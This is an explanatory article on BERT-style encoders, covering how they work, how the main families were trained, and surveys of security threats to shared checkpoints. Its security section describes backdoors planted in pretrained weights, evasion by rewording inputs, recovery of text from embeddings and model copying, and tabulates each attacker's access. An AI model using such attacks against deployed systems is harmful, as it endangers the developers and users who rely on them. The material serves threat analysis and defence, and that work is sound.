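# BERT-style encoders: the main families, the checkpoints they share, and the attacks that sharing allows

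## Pretrained encoders, fine-tuning and the attackers that surveys consider

BERT-style encoders are language models that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of generating text. Google researchers released the original, BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), in October 2018. RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa followed within two years, and newer models such as ModernBERT keep the basic design. Developers use these encoders to classify text, pick out names, find the passage that answers a question and run search engines. By October 2020, Google was using BERT on almost every English-language query.

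Very few developers train an encoder from scratch, because the first stage, pretraining, takes far more computation than adapting an existing model. A publisher pretrains the model on large amounts of unlabelled text and releases the result as a checkpoint, a set of files that holds the model's learned numbers (its weights), its configuration and its tokenizer. Other people download the checkpoint and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller labelled dataset for one task. Google spent four days on 64 specialised chips pretraining the larger of the two original BERT models, on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning it for a task could take about an hour on four such chips. Many systems start from the same few checkpoints, so a flaw in those files, or an attacker's ability to download them, matters for all of those systems at once.

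### One sentence through an encoder

Suppose a bank wants to separate complaints from other incoming messages, and a customer writes "The bank refused the loan." The tokenizer splits this text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words like these whole and splits rarer words into several pieces. It also adds the token [CLS] at the start and a closing marker at the end. The message becomes eight tokens, including the full stop.

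Each token then becomes a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the original models at 110 million weights. The starting vector is the sum of one part that depends on the token, one that depends on its position, and one that depends on whether it belongs to the first or second text, since some tasks compare two texts.

At this point nothing separates a bank that lends money from the bank of a river. Attention does that work. In each of BERT-base's twelve layers, the model computes three further vectors for every token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares each query with every key and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

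$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ in the new vector for token $i$, and $h_i$ is that new vector. The sum over $j$ runs across the whole sentence. So the new vector for "bank" draws on words to its left and to its right, "loan" among them. Each layer does this twelve times in parallel with different learned weights, combines the results and passes them through a further small network, one token at a time. (Researchers call the parallel copies "attention heads". They have nothing to do with the head described next.)

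After the last layer there is one output vector per token, eight in this case. A classifier commonly uses the output vector of [CLS], which corresponds to no word in the message and so can serve as a summary of all of it. The developer adds a small layer, the head, that turns this vector into probabilities for the possible labels:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\mathrm{[CLS]}} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per label, and $b$ has one number per label. With two labels, complaint and other, the head has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters, against 110 million in the encoder, so nearly all of the model's parameters came with the download. Other tasks need other heads. A head that labels each token separately can find names, and one that marks a start and an end can find an answer in a passage. A search engine may use no head and directly compare embeddings, the vectors of whole texts.

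Text-generating models such as GPT use the same attention formula, but they set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the exponential, so its weight becomes zero. "Bank" can then draw on "the" and on itself, but not on "loan". This restriction suits a model that repeatedly predicts the next token. An encoder learns from the context on both sides of a token and is bad at continuing a text. It returns a label, a score or a vector, which limits an attacker's goals to causing a wrong answer, copying the model, or learning about the text that a vector represents.

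### What the publisher, the developer and the user can each do

The publisher chooses the pretraining text, sets every weight in the checkpoint and supplies the tokenizer. It cannot see what happens afterwards, because it never receives the bank's labelled messages or the text from the bank's customers. Once the bank has downloaded a copy of the checkpoint, the publisher cannot change that copy.

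The developer at the bank can read all the files and change any number in them, but often can't get the pretraining text, and nobody can inspect 110 million weights by eye. The developer attaches a new head, runs labelled messages through the model, compares its answers with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, usually in the encoder and the head together. Some developers freeze the encoder and train only the head, which takes less computation. The bank's system then computes exactly the same vectors as the public checkpoint, so anyone who downloads that checkpoint can reproduce what the head receives. After deployment the developer also sees every message that customers send.

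The user types text and gets back a label, perhaps with a probability. The user can change only the input, which would be a weak position if the bank had trained its model privately from scratch. But a user who guesses which checkpoint the bank started from can download it, and then has a model closely related to the bank's to experiment with on their own computer for as long as they like.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this. A developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint and uploads the result becomes the publisher for whoever downloads it next. Companies also hire others to do the training, or buy labelled examples from strangers. Security surveys differ mostly in which of these cases they include.

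### The general surveys

Most of the vocabulary for these models comes from surveys that barely cover security. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, sort models by four criteria: whether a word's vector changes with its context, which architecture the model uses, which pretraining task produced it, and whether it extends the basic recipe, for example to handle many languages or biomedical text, or to make the model smaller. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA all use the encoder half of the transformer, but differ in pretraining task and training text. Their shared architecture gives some reason to expect that an attack designed for one will at least run on the others, though how well it works has to be tested. Qiu and colleagues also compare frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones and prefer fine-tuning as more general and convenient, since a frozen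 encoder needs a more elaborate task-specific model on top.

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) is a narrower survey, but more suggestive for security. It reviews over 150 studies of BERT alone, covering what the model encodes about grammar and the world, which layers hold that information, how to modify the model and how much of it can be removed. In one study, replacing names changed 85% of predictions in a task that asks which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In another, the predictions stayed the same when the experimenter shuffled the word order or removed subjects and objects. BERT can therefore overreact to irrelevant changes and miss important ones even when nobody is attacking it. Rogers and colleagues add that researchers do not yet understand well what the special tokens do. The [CLS] vector is a summary by convention, but the vectors of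 the other tokens also carry some sentence-level information.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-Trained Models*, cover the most ground, from early transfer learning to models that combine text and images. They treat every later model as a variant of either GPT, which is good at generating language, or BERT, which is good at understanding it, but concede that the boundary is vague. They give attacks one paragraph, in which they write that swapping words for synonyms can easily fool these models and call this a serious security threat in real-world applications. They also note that machine-made adversarial examples are often poor text and that people have had to help write more natural ones, which bears on how far to trust such results.

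All three surveys predate ModernBERT (2024) and the newer Ettin encoders, and those by Qiu and by Rogers, which first appeared in early 2020, also predate DeBERTa. All three are still good guides to how an encoder works, but their details on size, speed and input length describe an older generation. For example, Han and colleagues remark that most models of the time could not take more than 512 tokens.

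### Guo and colleagues' classification of threats

*Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* is a short survey devoted entirely to security. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022) present it as the first comprehensive security survey of pretrained language models. They describe each attack by the stage at which it happens (pretraining, fine-tuning or use), the party who carries it out (the publisher, the downstream developer or the user) and what that party is after.

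They distinguish four goals. In a backdoor attack, the publisher plants hidden behaviour in the checkpoint, so that the bank's filter works normally except when a message contains a chosen trigger, which makes it give the wrong label. Guo and colleagues separate backdoors whose maker knows the victim's task from those designed to work on any task. In an evasion attack, a user leaves the model untouched and rewords a message, changing single words or whole sentences, until the filter gets it wrong. Data privacy attacks recover the message behind an embedding, a keyword in that message, or part of the training data. Model privacy attacks copy the deployed model by querying it. Guo and colleagues distinguish copies that match the original model's accuracy from copies that match its behaviour, but the labels they give these two types in their text are reversed in their table, so the labels are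 unreliable for classifying a particular attack.

The survey is mostly about encoders, although its title covers all pretrained language models. In its table of attacks, 27 of the 35 entries list only "autoencoding" models as targets, which learn by repairing corrupted text, as BERT does. The table has 17 entries for evasion, 7 for backdoors, 6 for data privacy and 5 for model privacy. By 2022 researchers had spent far more effort on fooling encoders than on stealing from them, but these counts are weak evidence of which attack is more likely in practice.

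The scheme is distinctive for its account of why sharing a checkpoint helps attackers. Guo and colleagues name two kinds of transfer. "Portrait" transfer runs from a checkpoint to the models that developers make from it. The bank's filter inherits useful knowledge of language this way, and it can inherit a backdoor too. "Landscape" transfer runs between downstream models, as when a text that fools one classifier also fools another. Guo and colleagues expect it to be stronger when both models come from the same checkpoint. For clarity, the rest of the discussion calls the first kind "transfer from checkpoint to downstream model" and the second "transfer between downstream models".

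Both claims are empirical, and Guo and colleagues state them more firmly than a survey can justify. They write, for example, that a planted backdoor cannot be removed during fine-tuning, but whether that holds depends on the backdoor and on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

The surveys also use the idea of transfer between downstream models very broadly. They say it enables model copying, even though copying doesn't involve moving an attack from one victim to another. The copier benefits from having their own copy of the checkpoint that the victim started from. Having that checkpoint also helps attackers with evasion and recovering text, so it probably deserves its own category.

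Guo and colleagues assign the reconstruction of text from embeddings to a curious developer, but a developer who runs the encoder already has the text. The attack makes more sense for someone who receives or steals only the vectors, such as the host of a search database. Guo and colleagues also leave out developers who plant backdoors during fine-tuning, because they consider this no different from attacking a standalone model. That is technically fair, but it overlooks the risk to anyone who downloads a ready-made classifier from a stranger. The publisher in their scheme only tampers with the model's answers, whereas *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes a publisher who corrupts a checkpoint to steal the data on which the victim later fine-tunes it.

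### Later security surveys and the move to generative models

Later surveys fill some of these gaps. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, deal only with backdoors and sort them by what the attacker can reach. They keep pretrained models of the BERT kind apart from large language models (LLMs) and describe four attack surfaces:

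- a pretrained model that the victim will fine-tune in full
- a pretrained model that the victim will adapt by training only a small number of parameters
- a finished model whose training the attacker can influence, which is the case that Guo and colleagues set aside
- an LLM

*Privacy in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler division, based on whether the attacker releases a dataset, a pretrained model or a fine-tuned model. This may be the most useful scheme for a developer deciding what to download.

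The surveys define attacker access differently. In security research, a "white-box" attacker sees the inside of a system, a "black-box" attacker sees only its answers, and "grey-box" falls between. Cheng and colleagues apply the terms to the attacker's knowledge of the victim. They call an attacker who takes on outsourced training white-box, and one who knows the architecture and the task but not the data or the training method grey-box. They class backdoors built to work on any task as black-box, even though the attacker controls every weight in the checkpoint. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, start from access to the training data or the model and class backdoor attacks in general as white-box. The same attack can be black-box in one survey and white-box in the other, so the labels are a poor basis for comparing results across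 papers.

The bigger change is in which models the surveys cover. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as an LLM only if it has more than a billion parameters. BERT's larger version has 340 million, so it appears in the survey as history. The survey first describes backdoors, adversarial examples, membership inference and model copying as "traditional" risks of small models, then turns to new ones, such as attacks on human-feedback training and on agents. It does not claim that the old problems are solved. Its list of attackers is also longer than Guo and colleagues' and useful for encoders, because it includes people who contribute poisoned training examples and hired trainers who tamper with the model before handing it over. One of its five scenarios is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents,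 commonly with an encoder, before it answers.

Surveys that have shifted their focus to LLMs often still include encoders in the details. Zhou and colleagues list no encoder-only model in their overview of popular LLMs, but their table of attacks includes BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa as victims. They explain that they included earlier work on pretrained models because LLM attacks build on it. Surveys of model extraction, or model copying, also include encoders. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) covers text models from BERT to LLMs together, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) cites several attacks on BERT-based services despite its title. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work on poisoned pretrained weights alongside work on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a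 chatbot past its safety rules.

Surveys from 2026 differ in their coverage of attacks on encoders. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still cites the copying of BERT-based services and weight poisoning. The overview of attacks in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers LLMs, models that combine text and images, and image generators, and lists jailbreaks as a danger to all of them. Encoders do not fit this focus on jailbreaks, because a classifier such as a complaint filter has no safety rules to get past. Experimental work continues, however. *Patronus* (2025) studies how to find and mitigate backdoors that pass from pretrained language models to the models built on them. The omission of encoders from a recent survey is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and mostly reflects what researchers have focused on.

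Because the surveys use the access labels differently, the table below describes in plain words what each attacker needs. It also includes the files and names through which users obtain a checkpoint, an attack surface that Guo and colleagues' scheme lacks.

| Attack surface | Attacker | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a checkpoint | Publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Control of the weights before the developer downloads them |
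| Model files, loading code and repository names | Anyone who can upload to a model hub | An account, and a victim who downloads from it |
| Fine-tuning | Contributor of labelled data, or hired trainer | Some of the training examples, or the whole training run |
| Input text | User | Queries to the deployed model; a copy of its checkpoint helps |
| Answers of the deployed model (copying it) | User | Many queries; a copy of its checkpoint helps |
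| Embeddings | Anyone who receives or steals them | The vectors, plus the encoder or the ability to query it |
| Training data | User, or holder of the fine-tuned model | Probabilities from the model, or its weights |

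## How BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa are trained

Each of these five encoders has a tokenizer and a stack of attention layers that outputs one vector per token. The families differ mainly in how the training text was split into tokens, how much text was used and what the training task was. ALBERT and DeBERTa also change the layers themselves.

The original papers evaluate each change by fine-tuning the model and scoring it on standard tests. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its score is the percentage of right answers. In SQuAD, the model finds the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question, with partial credit for an overlapping answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. GLUE is an average score over a collection of tasks that includes MNLI. The scores below date from 2018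 to 2021 and are too old to be a basis for choosing a model today. They are still useful where two versions of a model differ in one respect, because the gap between their scores is evidence of that difference's effect.

### BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained the model in two sizes. BERT-base is the twelve-layer model from the bank example. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters in total. Both use the WordPiece tokenizer, whose 30,000 entries include word endings, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus a piece for "less". Training went through the 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia about 40 times, in a million steps of 256 sequences each. Nine-tenths of those steps used sequences of 128 tokens, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. The rest used the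 full 512.

The main exercise is masked language modelling. An encoder reads in both directions, so it can't train the way GPT does: if the task were to predict "loan" and "loan" stood in the input, the model could simply copy it. The training program therefore picks 15% of the tokens at random and alters the text at those positions, and the model has to recover the originals. Write $x$ for the original text, $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of chosen positions. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

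$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a temporary head assigns to the right token, out of the whole vocabulary. The program would pick about one token from "The bank refused the loan." If it hides "loan" and the model assigns "loan" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

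BERT's training program replaces a chosen token with [MASK] 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. Masking every chosen token would create a larger mismatch with the text that the bank later feeds in, which never contains [MASK]. A text of 512 tokens has about 77 chosen positions, of which roughly 61 become [MASK], 8 become random tokens and 8 stay the same. Any ordinary-looking token might be one that the model has to predict, so the model needs a useful vector for every position.

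The exact split made little difference to MNLI accuracy after fine-tuning: 84.3 when Devlin and colleagues used [MASK] every time, and 84.2 with the usual mixture. It mattered more when they froze the encoder and used its vectors to find names in text, where using [MASK] every time lowered the score from 94.9 to 94.0. Fine-tuning can correct some of the mismatch, but a frozen encoder's weights don't change.

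BERT's second pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text, and half the time the second follows the first. Otherwise it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. A small head on the [CLS] vector predicts which case it is, and the final model is right 97% to 98% of the time. The total loss is the sum of this task's loss and the masked-language-modelling loss. Only next-sentence prediction trains the [CLS] vector directly during pretraining, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

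The BERT paper measured what each part contributed by retraining BERT-base with parts removed. Removing next-sentence prediction lowered the score by 3.5 points on a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, but by only 0.5 on MNLI and 0.6 on SQuAD. Also making the model read only from left to right, as GPT does, was much worse, lowering SQuAD by another ten points, from 87.9 to 77.8. Adding a bidirectional layer on top recovered much of that loss but hurt other tasks. Deeper models also did better on MNLI, from 77.9 with three layers to 86.6 with 24, though vector size changed as well.

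### RoBERTa

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it more carefully, and found that Google had stopped training far too early. RoBERTa is a training recipe, and part of the paper's point is that most of the ingredients are dull.

One of RoBERTa's changes is to choose new hidden positions every time a passage is fed to the model. BERT's program chose them before training and made ten copies of the text with different choices, so 40 passes over the text used each version four times. RoBERTa's change had a tiny effect, raising the score on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.4 points and lowering it on MNLI by 0.3.

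Liu and colleagues also removed next-sentence prediction and filled each input with continuous text. When no input crossed a document boundary, MNLI rose from 84.0 to 84.7 and SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7 to 79.7. This contradicts the BERT paper, which found that removing the task hurt performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin's team may have removed the loss but kept feeding the model pairs of segments, which would explain the disagreement, although neither paper settles it.

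Increasing the batch size from 256 sequences to about 2,000, while holding the total number of training sequences constant, also raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7 to 85.2. The gain disappeared at 8,000, but Liu and colleagues used that size anyway because large batches are easier to spread over many machines.

RoBERTa also replaced BERT's WordPiece tokenizer with a byte-level one, which can encode any input because its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer pieces. The tokenizer never needs the "unknown" token that WordPiece substitutes for characters missing from its list, and the text needs no cleaning beforehand. The change adds about 15 million parameters to the base model and 20 million to the large one, all in the table that holds a vector for each token.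 Early experiments also showed slightly worse scores on some tasks, which Liu and colleagues accepted in exchange for an encoding that works on any text.

They then combined the changes in a model of BERT-large's size and added text and training time step by step:

| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 81.8 |
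| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 |

The largest gain over BERT comes in the first RoBERTa row, before any new text is added. The improved recipe may not explain all of it, because that row uses the same text sources as BERT but trains on three times as many sequences, all at full length. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) puts the computation for that row at 3.4 times BERT-large's, and for the last row at about 17 times. At equal training length, ten times more text added only 0.3 points on MNLI.

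The new text came from 63 million news articles (76 GB), web pages that Reddit users had linked to (38 GB) and a selection of story-like web text (31 GB). Liu and colleagues note that their experiments can't separate the effect of more text from that of more varied text.

### ALBERT

By 2019, these models were becoming difficult to fit in the memory of the chips that trained them. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen et al., 2019) identified weights that a BERT-like model could do without, most of them in two places.

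The first is the table of token vectors. BERT-base stores 768 numbers for each of its 30,000 tokens:

$$30{,}000 \times 768 = 23{,}040{,}000$$

Lan and colleagues reasoned that a token's entry could be much shorter, because it is the same in every sentence and carries no context. ALBERT stores 128 numbers per token and uses one extra matrix to stretch them to 768:

$$30{,}000 \times 128 + 128 \times 768 = 3{,}840{,}000 + 98{,}304 = 3{,}938{,}304$$

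This is called a factorised embedding because two thin matrices replace one large one. It removes about 19 million parameters, or 83% of the embedding table. In a version of the model with no other savings, the average score over five tasks fell from 82.3 to 81.7.

The other saving is larger. A single BERT-base layer holds about 7.1 million weights, and BERT has twelve different ones. ALBERT has one, and applies it twelve times. If $H^{(l)}$ stands for the token vectors after layer $l$, the two designs are

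$$\text{BERT: } H^{(l)} = f_{\theta_l}\big(H^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad \text{ALBERT: } H^{(l)} = f_{\theta}\big(H^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The only difference is the missing index on $\theta$. Twelve layers' worth of weights, about 85 million, shrink to 7.1 million, and with the small token table the whole of ALBERT-base comes to about 11 million. (Lan and colleagues round it to 12 million. *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) lists 11,124,521. It also gives 206 million for the largest version, ALBERT-xxlarge, where the original paper has 235 million in its table and 233 million in its text. Adding up the matrices supports the lower figure.)

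Sharing weights saves memory, but every token still passes through twelve rounds of attention and multiplication, just as in BERT-base. ALBERT-large did go through its training data 1.7 times as fast as BERT-large, which Lan and colleagues attribute to less communication between chips and fewer computations. The chips had only 18 million weights to update and exchange, instead of 334 million. ALBERT-xxlarge also has fewer parameters than BERT-large, but its vectors are 4,096 numbers long, and it trained at about a third of BERT-large's speed. Clark and colleagues estimate that the best ALBERT took roughly ten times as much computation to train as the longest-trained RoBERTa.

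Sharing weights across layers also lowers accuracy. With the small token table, the average score was 81.6 when each layer had its own weights and 80.1 when the layers shared all of them. Nearly all of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward part of the layer, the small network that processes tokens one at a time. Sharing only the attention weights did not lower the score, which was 81.7. Lan and colleagues still shared all the weights, and used the saved parameters to make the layers wider. After about the same training time (32 to 34 hours), ALBERT-xxlarge averaged 88.7 and BERT-large 87.2.

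ALBERT uses a SentencePiece tokenizer, again with 30,000 entries. Its version of masked language modelling hides runs of one, two or three words. By the paper's formula, 55% of the runs are single words, 27% are pairs and 18% are triples.

ALBERT replaces next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction. Lan and colleagues suspected that BERT's task was too easy, because a passage from another document usually has another topic, and detecting a change of topic takes little understanding. Sentence-order prediction always uses two consecutive stretches of one document and swaps them half the time. The topic is the same either way, so the model has to determine which order makes sense.

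The ALBERT paper tested whether BERT's next-sentence prediction mostly teaches a model to recognise topics. A model trained on next-sentence prediction scored 52.0% on sentence ordering, about the same as chance. A model trained on sentence ordering scored 86.5% on that task and 78.9% on next-sentence prediction, without having been trained on the latter. The average over five downstream tasks was 79.0 with no sentence task, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence ordering. This is good evidence that next-sentence prediction mostly taught topics, and it is consistent with RoBERTa losing nothing when it dropped the task.

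### ELECTRA

One inefficiency of masked language modelling is that the model processes all 512 tokens of a text but is trained on its predictions for only 77 of them. Clark and colleagues designed replaced-token detection so that the model makes a prediction for every token and learns from each one.

ELECTRA trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator is a small masked language model. In each input, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the generator fills the gaps by sampling from its predicted probabilities. The discriminator then predicts whether each token in the filled-in text is the original. For example, if "refused" is hidden in "The bank refused the loan.", the generator might replace it with "approved". The new sentence still makes sense, so the discriminator has to detect the replacement from subtle signs that it fits less well. If the generator restores "refused",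 the token counts as original.

For the token at position $t$, the discriminator's output is the probability that it is original:

$$D(x,t) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w^\top h_D(x)_t\big)$$

where $h_D(x)_t$ is the output vector at that position and $w$ is a single learned vector. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the token matches the original text and 0 if not. For a corrupted text $x^{\mathrm{c}}$ of $n$ tokens, the discriminator's loss is

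$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Disc}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_t \log D(x^{\mathrm{c}},t) + (1-y_t)\log\big(1-D(x^{\mathrm{c}},t)\big) \Big]$$

and the two networks train together on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}(\text{generator}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Disc}}(\text{discriminator}), \qquad \lambda = 50$$

The discriminator's loss needs a large weight, $\lambda = 50$, because the generator's loss would otherwise dominate. Guessing uniformly among 30,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.3, compared with 0.7 for guessing between two answers. After pretraining, the developer discards the generator and fine-tunes only the discriminator, which is the model people call ELECTRA.

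ELECTRA's generator trains only to predict the hidden tokens, though some descriptions say it tries to fool the discriminator, as in the image-making systems called generative adversarial networks. Clark and colleagues did try a version that rewarded the generator for fooling the discriminator. It beat BERT but did worse than standard ELECTRA, and its generator predicted 58% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 65% for the standard generator. Generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best, perhaps because the better substitutes from stronger generators made the discriminator's task too hard.

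In a 512-token text, then, 512 tokens give ELECTRA's discriminator a training signal, against 77 for BERT, or nearly seven times as many. That count alone proves little, since a yes-or-no answer about one token carries much less information than its exact identity. The better evidence is a set of intermediate models that Clark and colleagues built between BERT and ELECTRA, each with one difference from its neighbour:

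- BERT scored 82.2 on GLUE.
- A BERT whose gaps contained the generator's guesses instead of [MASK] scored 82.4.
- The same model, when it had to predict the identity of every token, scored 84.3.
- ELECTRA scored 85.0, but only 82.4 when its loss counted just the 15% of positions that the program had hidden.

Removing [MASK] therefore accounts for 0.2 of the 2.8 points between BERT and ELECTRA, and learning from every token accounts for 1.9. The last 0.7 comes from training the model to predict whether each token is original instead of which token belongs there. Clark and colleagues guess that this helps because the model doesn't have to learn the full range of possible tokens at every position, though they say this needs more analysis.

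ELECTRA otherwise copies BERT's architecture and WordPiece vocabulary, and comes in small (14 million parameters), base (110 million) and large (335 million) sizes. The gain was largest for the small model, which trained in four days on one GPU and scored 79.9 on GLUE, against 75.1 for a BERT of the same size trained with the same amount of computation. The large model roughly matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of its computation, but this comparison is less controlled because the two models were trained on different text. Also, the large BERT that Clark and colleagues trained for comparison scored below a RoBERTa with slightly less training, which they take as a sign that their settings could be improved.

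### DeBERTa

BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA use a single vector to encode both a token's content and its position. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate vector for each.

In DeBERTa, attention between two tokens depends on their content and on the distance between them, and each has its own query and key matrices. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, before the exponential, is

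$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3d}}\Big(q^c_i \cdot k^c_j \;+\; q^c_i \cdot k^r_{\delta(i,j)} \;+\; k^c_j \cdot q^r_{\delta(j,i)}\Big)$$

The superscript $c$ marks vectors computed from content and $r$ those computed from relative position. The function $\delta$ gives the signed distance between the tokens, and the model treats all distances beyond 512 alike. The first term compares the content of the two tokens regardless of their positions. The second combines the content of token $i$ with the distance, so a verb like "refused" can give weight to the tokens shortly after it, whatever they are. The third combines the distance with the content of token $j$. He and colleagues left out a fourth term, position with position, because it would add little when positions are only relative. Because the sum has three terms, they divide it by $\sqrt{3d}$, where $d$ is the vector length, to keep training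 stable.

The distances between words aren't always enough to predict a hidden word. The DeBERTa paper gives the example "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both words follow "new", but only "store" is the subject of the sentence. DeBERTa therefore also uses absolute positions, which it adds just before predicting the hidden tokens. The paper reports that this worked much better than adding them at the start, as BERT does, and conjectures that adding them early gets in the way of learning about relative position.

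DeBERTa is pretrained with ordinary masked language modelling and uses RoBERTa's byte-level vocabulary. The large model has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, like BERT-large, and took 20 days to train on 96 graphics processors. It trained on 78 GB of text, about half as much as RoBERTa, and processed about half as many sequences. It scored 91.1 on MNLI, against RoBERTa's 90.2, and 90.7 on SQuAD 2.0, against 89.4. These higher scores with less training are fair evidence that the new attention helps.

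DeBERTa's best-known result is weaker evidence for its design. In January 2021, a 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, against a human baseline of 89.8. But He and colleagues had also fine-tuned that version with a method that slightly disturbs the token vectors and trains the model to give the same answer anyway. They didn't use this method on any other model in the paper, so size, attention and fine-tuning all changed together.

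*DeBERTaV3* (2021) keeps DeBERTa's attention but trains the main model, the discriminator, with ELECTRA's replaced-token detection instead of masked language modelling. The generator is as wide as the discriminator but half as deep. In a comparison of models trained on books and Wikipedia, changing the training task alone added 2.5 points on MNLI and 3.8 on SQuAD 2.0.

*DeBERTaV3* also changes how the generator and discriminator share their table of token vectors. In ELECTRA, both networks adjust the same table, which raised the GLUE score from 83.6 with separate tables to 84.3. But the two tasks conflict, because predicting a hidden token favours similar vectors for words of similar meaning, while telling a substitute from the original favours vectors that are easy to separate. *DeBERTaV3* lets the discriminator use the generator's table without altering it during training, and has the discriminator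 learn a separate correction. This improved the results further.

### The five designs side by side

The table below lists the design facts relevant to security work. None of the original papers tests its model against an attacker. The papers all name their training text, but readers may not be able to get the same text. All five families used BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels that its creators no longer distribute. Wikipedia and OpenWebText are still public, and anyone could try to repeat the news crawl, though probably not with identical results. The licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, cover the released models and code, not the training text. Both let anyone alter a checkpoint and publish the result.

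| Family | Tokenizer and vocabulary | Weight sharing | Pretraining objective | Openness of the training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece, 30,000 | None between layers | Masked language modelling; next-sentence prediction | Wikipedia public; BookCorpus withdrawn | Apache 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | Byte-level BPE, 50,000 | None between layers | Masked language modelling | As BERT, plus news and web text from public sources | MIT |
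| ALBERT | SentencePiece, 30,000 | One layer's weights at every depth | Masked language modelling; sentence-order prediction | As BERT; the best-scoring versions added RoBERTa's and XLNet's text | Apache 2.0 |
| ELECTRA | WordPiece, 30,000 | None between layers; token vectors shared with the generator during pretraining | Replaced-token detection | As BERT for most experiments; the large model added collections such as Gigaword, which needs a licence | Apache 2.0 |
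| DeBERTa | Byte-level BPE, 50,000 | Only the relative-position vectors, across all layers | Masked language modelling | As RoBERTa, without the news articles | MIT |
| DeBERTaV3 | SentencePiece, 128,000 | As DeBERTa, plus one-way sharing of the generator's token vectors | Replaced-token detection | BookCorpus and Wikipedia in the test above; more web text for the released models | MIT |

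## Distilled, specialised and newer encoders

Those licences let anyone build on a released checkpoint, and many of the encoders that developers download today descend from an older one. A descendant may start from the older model's weights, learn to reproduce its computations without holding any of its weights, or reuse only its design and tokenizer. The bank needs to know which of these happened to work out whether a flaw in BERT's weights could have reached its complaint filter. Model cards, the descriptions that publishers post with their checkpoints, don't always make that clear.

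### Distillation

BERT-base may be too slow for a bank that has a lot of messages to process. Distillation trains a smaller, faster model, the student, to reproduce what a larger one, the teacher, computes on the same text.

One way to do this uses the teacher's probabilities. For "The bank refused the [MASK].", ordinary masked language modelling has a single right answer, "loan". A teacher might give 0.6 to "loan" and 0.2 to "request", and spread the rest thinly over the vocabulary. The student's loss at that position is

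$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $p_S$ the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student also learns that "request" would have fitted.

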